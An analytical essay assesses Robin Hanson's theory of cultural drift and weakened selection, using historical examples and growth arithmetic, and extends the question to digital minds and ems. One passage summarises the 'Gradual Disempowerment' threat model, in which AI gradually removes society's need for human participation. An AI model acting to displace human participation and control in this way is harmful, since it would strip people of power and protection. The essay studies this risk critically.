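Since 2024 Hanson has developed a wider theory of why modern values are maladaptive. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he describes the world of 1700 as hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people living near the edge of survival. If one adopted a harmful marriage custom, it would shrink and its neighbours would absorb it. In an earlier interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he accepted that such cultures often went wrong, but said that famine, disease and invasion removed the ones that made many mistakes.

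By drift Hanson means cultural change that comes neither from selection nor from some inherited way of responding to circumstances. He thinks four things determine whether selection can keep drift in check:

- how many different cultures there are
- how heavily a culture pays for bad customs
- how fast its circumstances change
- how fast cultures change for reasons unrelated to success

Hanson argues that all four conditions for cultural evolution have worsened. Cultures vary less, because nations absorbed the villages and elites everywhere now share much the same culture. Selection is weaker, because rich and peaceful societies seldom die out. Circumstances change faster, with the world economy doubling about every 20 years instead of every thousand, and youth movements deliberately change values. He sees falling fertility as the main symptom, and expects it to shrink the population and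 then halt innovation.

The theory applies to customs that people cannot change on their own. A family can choose its own food but not its country's laws. Hanson's example is organ donation (he presumably means paid donation), which he says only Iran allows. However well the policy worked there, it could spread only if other countries changed their laws.

Hanson looked for evidence that selection has weakened by asking three large language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to judge whether each change moved towards the ways of foragers or of farmers. According to *Staying Like Foragers*, 37 per cent of the changes the models could classify moved towards forager ways between 1400 and 1726. The share was 59 per cent in the next century, 65 per cent in the one after that, and 89 per cent in the last.

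The trend fits Hanson's theory, but the same models selected and scored the changes, and they may have learned from writers who see history much as he does. Wealth could also produce this pattern directly. For example, English labourers took more free days when their wages rose after the Black Death, while still facing famine, plague and war.

### Did selection discipline farming societies?

Hanson says that farming cultures had roughly a thousand years, or forty generations, to adapt to each doubling of the economy. For a custom to fall from half of the population to a hundredth in that time, s must be about 11 per cent. Tibetan celibacy might have reached that level if brothers' extra children made up for none of the loss. The other practices were far below it. The English estimates imply that after a thousand years, between a fifth and a third of people would still have kept the holy days,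 and at least 45 per cent would still have paid for churches.

Selection in farming societies was therefore strong enough to remove ruinous customs, but not the moderately expensive ones on which people spent much of their surplus. Hanson could reply that he means ruinous customs, most of which vanished without leaving a record. The Xhosa cattle killing, which ended within a year, supports that reply.

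There were also fewer distinct sets of customs in competition than there were villages. The Tsembaga are the kind of small, poor and warlike community that Hanson describes, but the neighbours who might have displaced them held similar pig festivals. In medieval Europe, thousands of villages paid tithes to one Church and kept many of the same feasts.

Hanson makes some of these concessions himself. In the interview on drift, he treats Christianity and the cities as exceptions to his picture of 1700. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, a post about competition since the first animals, he writes that farming empires rose and fell about every 300 years and seem often to have fallen because their norms decayed from within. He concludes that group selection "was often not a healthy evolutionary process within big farmer empires". His qualification applies to much of the evidence, because most of the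 tithes, monasteries and temples in the historical record belonged to large states or churches.

Hanson's favourite example of a successful culture supports the same conclusion. He says that Christians in the Roman Empire doubled in number every 20 years for three centuries. If they started with 1,000 people, fifteen doublings would have brought them to about 33 million. Assuming the empire's total population barely changed, everyone else had an s of about 58 per cent per generation relative to the Christians. Births alone could hardly explain this, since each Christian woman would have needed nearly five children who survived to adulthood. Converts must have made up much of the difference. Christianity then spread monasteries and tithes across Europe. Competition between cultures can be very fast, but it acts on whole packages of practices, and a successful package may include expensive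 ones.

The same arithmetic raises a problem for Hanson's claim that selection is now weak. He says the Amish, who number 400,000, have also doubled every 20 years for over a century. If the rest of the world's population stayed constant, it too would have an s of 58 per cent relative to the Amish, many times the figure for tithes or holy days. Differences in births between cultures are larger today than any in the pre-industrial evidence.

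Hanson's best answer is that selection has to keep up with faster change. A farming custom with an s of 2 per cent lost a little over half of its odds in the thousand years the economy took to double. The mainstream loses half of its odds against the Amish in 20 years, but the economy now also doubles in that time. Relative to the pace of change, selection between these two cultures is about as strong as selection against a tithe used to be. The Amish also start from a very small base, and would need more than 280 years to match the world's present population.

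The interviewer suggested that the mainstream could last much longer by recruiting from fertile groups, as European towns did for centuries when their deaths exceeded their births. Hanson replied that a large, rich civilisation can attract such recruits only while it stays large and rich. Population figures support his view for now, because the Amish are far too few to replace the children that billions of other people are not having.

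### Would digital minds escape drift?

Hanson now doubts that a return to subsistence would be enough to make values adaptive again. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects much stronger selection, because firms could make digital minds faster than the economy could grow. But the minds' circumstances would also change faster, and they might inherit our admiration for people who try to change culture. Their cultures could become more or less varied, because cheap communication would bring them together, while different groups might handle the transition from humans differently. In the interview on drift, he says that AI would plausibly fix only one of his four conditions, and that this may not be enough.

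Hanson is somewhat more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because he thinks people will let markets govern the lives of AIs more than they let markets govern their own. One reader of the post objected that he had conflated several meanings of "adaptive". An AI that earns a profit for its owner gets copied, but its success need not help human families or human culture to survive. An em likewise multiplies when other people want to buy its work. This is an important difference from the past, when a farmer who grew more food could feed more of his own children.

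*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. It warns that AI could remove this need step by step, without a sudden takeover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, singles out its argument that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but will no longer have to once machines do the work.

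This could threaten human values even if their holders had plenty of children. In an interview summarised by Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that citizens would become a liability to their governments. A government that tried to preserve their rights might then be at a disadvantage against one that restricted them. A medieval king was less free to treat peasants as a liability, because he needed them alive to grow his grain and fill his army.

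Hanson is less worried about humans in the em era. He compares them to today's retirees, who earn no wages but whom we rarely rob or kill. Econlib quotes his view that humans might stay rich while most beings descended from us live near subsistence. Humans would then be a comfortable elite, whose costly values would not count against his argument. But monks also lived off property, and Emperor Wuzong and Henry VIII seized it when they needed money.

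These forecasts also depend on continued technical progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios. Hanson is unsure that this progress will continue. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he estimates that about 70 years' worth of innovation remains before falling population brings a long pause, and he thinks human-level AI will most likely not arrive by then. A reader replied that 70 years is a very long time given what AI can already do, and the recent pace of AI progress supports that view.

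### Agreements to limit competition

Competitors can also accept common limits, such as the feast days that English church courts enforced. A law that capped the number of copies or gave every em a day of rest might protect costly values in the same way. Hanson told Gizmodo that minimum-wage laws could keep em wages up, though employers would then have a reason to run their ems elsewhere.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that strong global coordination could stop wages from falling to subsistence, but that the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. Other parts of the book make such coordination look easier. He thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans. A copy of a police officer could read private files, report only the crimes it found, and then be deleted. People might accept far more inspection under those conditions than they do now.

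Hanson takes such limits seriously enough to spend much of his recent posts arguing against them. He fears that people will love AIs so much that they shield them from markets, or fear AIs so much that they tie them by law to human culture. He says other opponents want to restrict the reproduction of all minds in order to prevent strong selection. If many people want these restrictions and governments can enforce them, future pressure may be weaker than the past suggests, since no medieval ruler could have set rules for the whole world. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, Hanson allowed that competition might become limited in some ways, but said he expected it to remain mostly strong.

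An agreement to limit competition would have to include nearly everyone. The Moriori lost their islands to people who had never agreed to their law against killing. In an em economy, outsiders could catch up quickly. A city that refused to limit copying, and started with a thousandth of the world's ems, could match all the other cities combined in ten months if its population doubled every month while theirs stayed constant.
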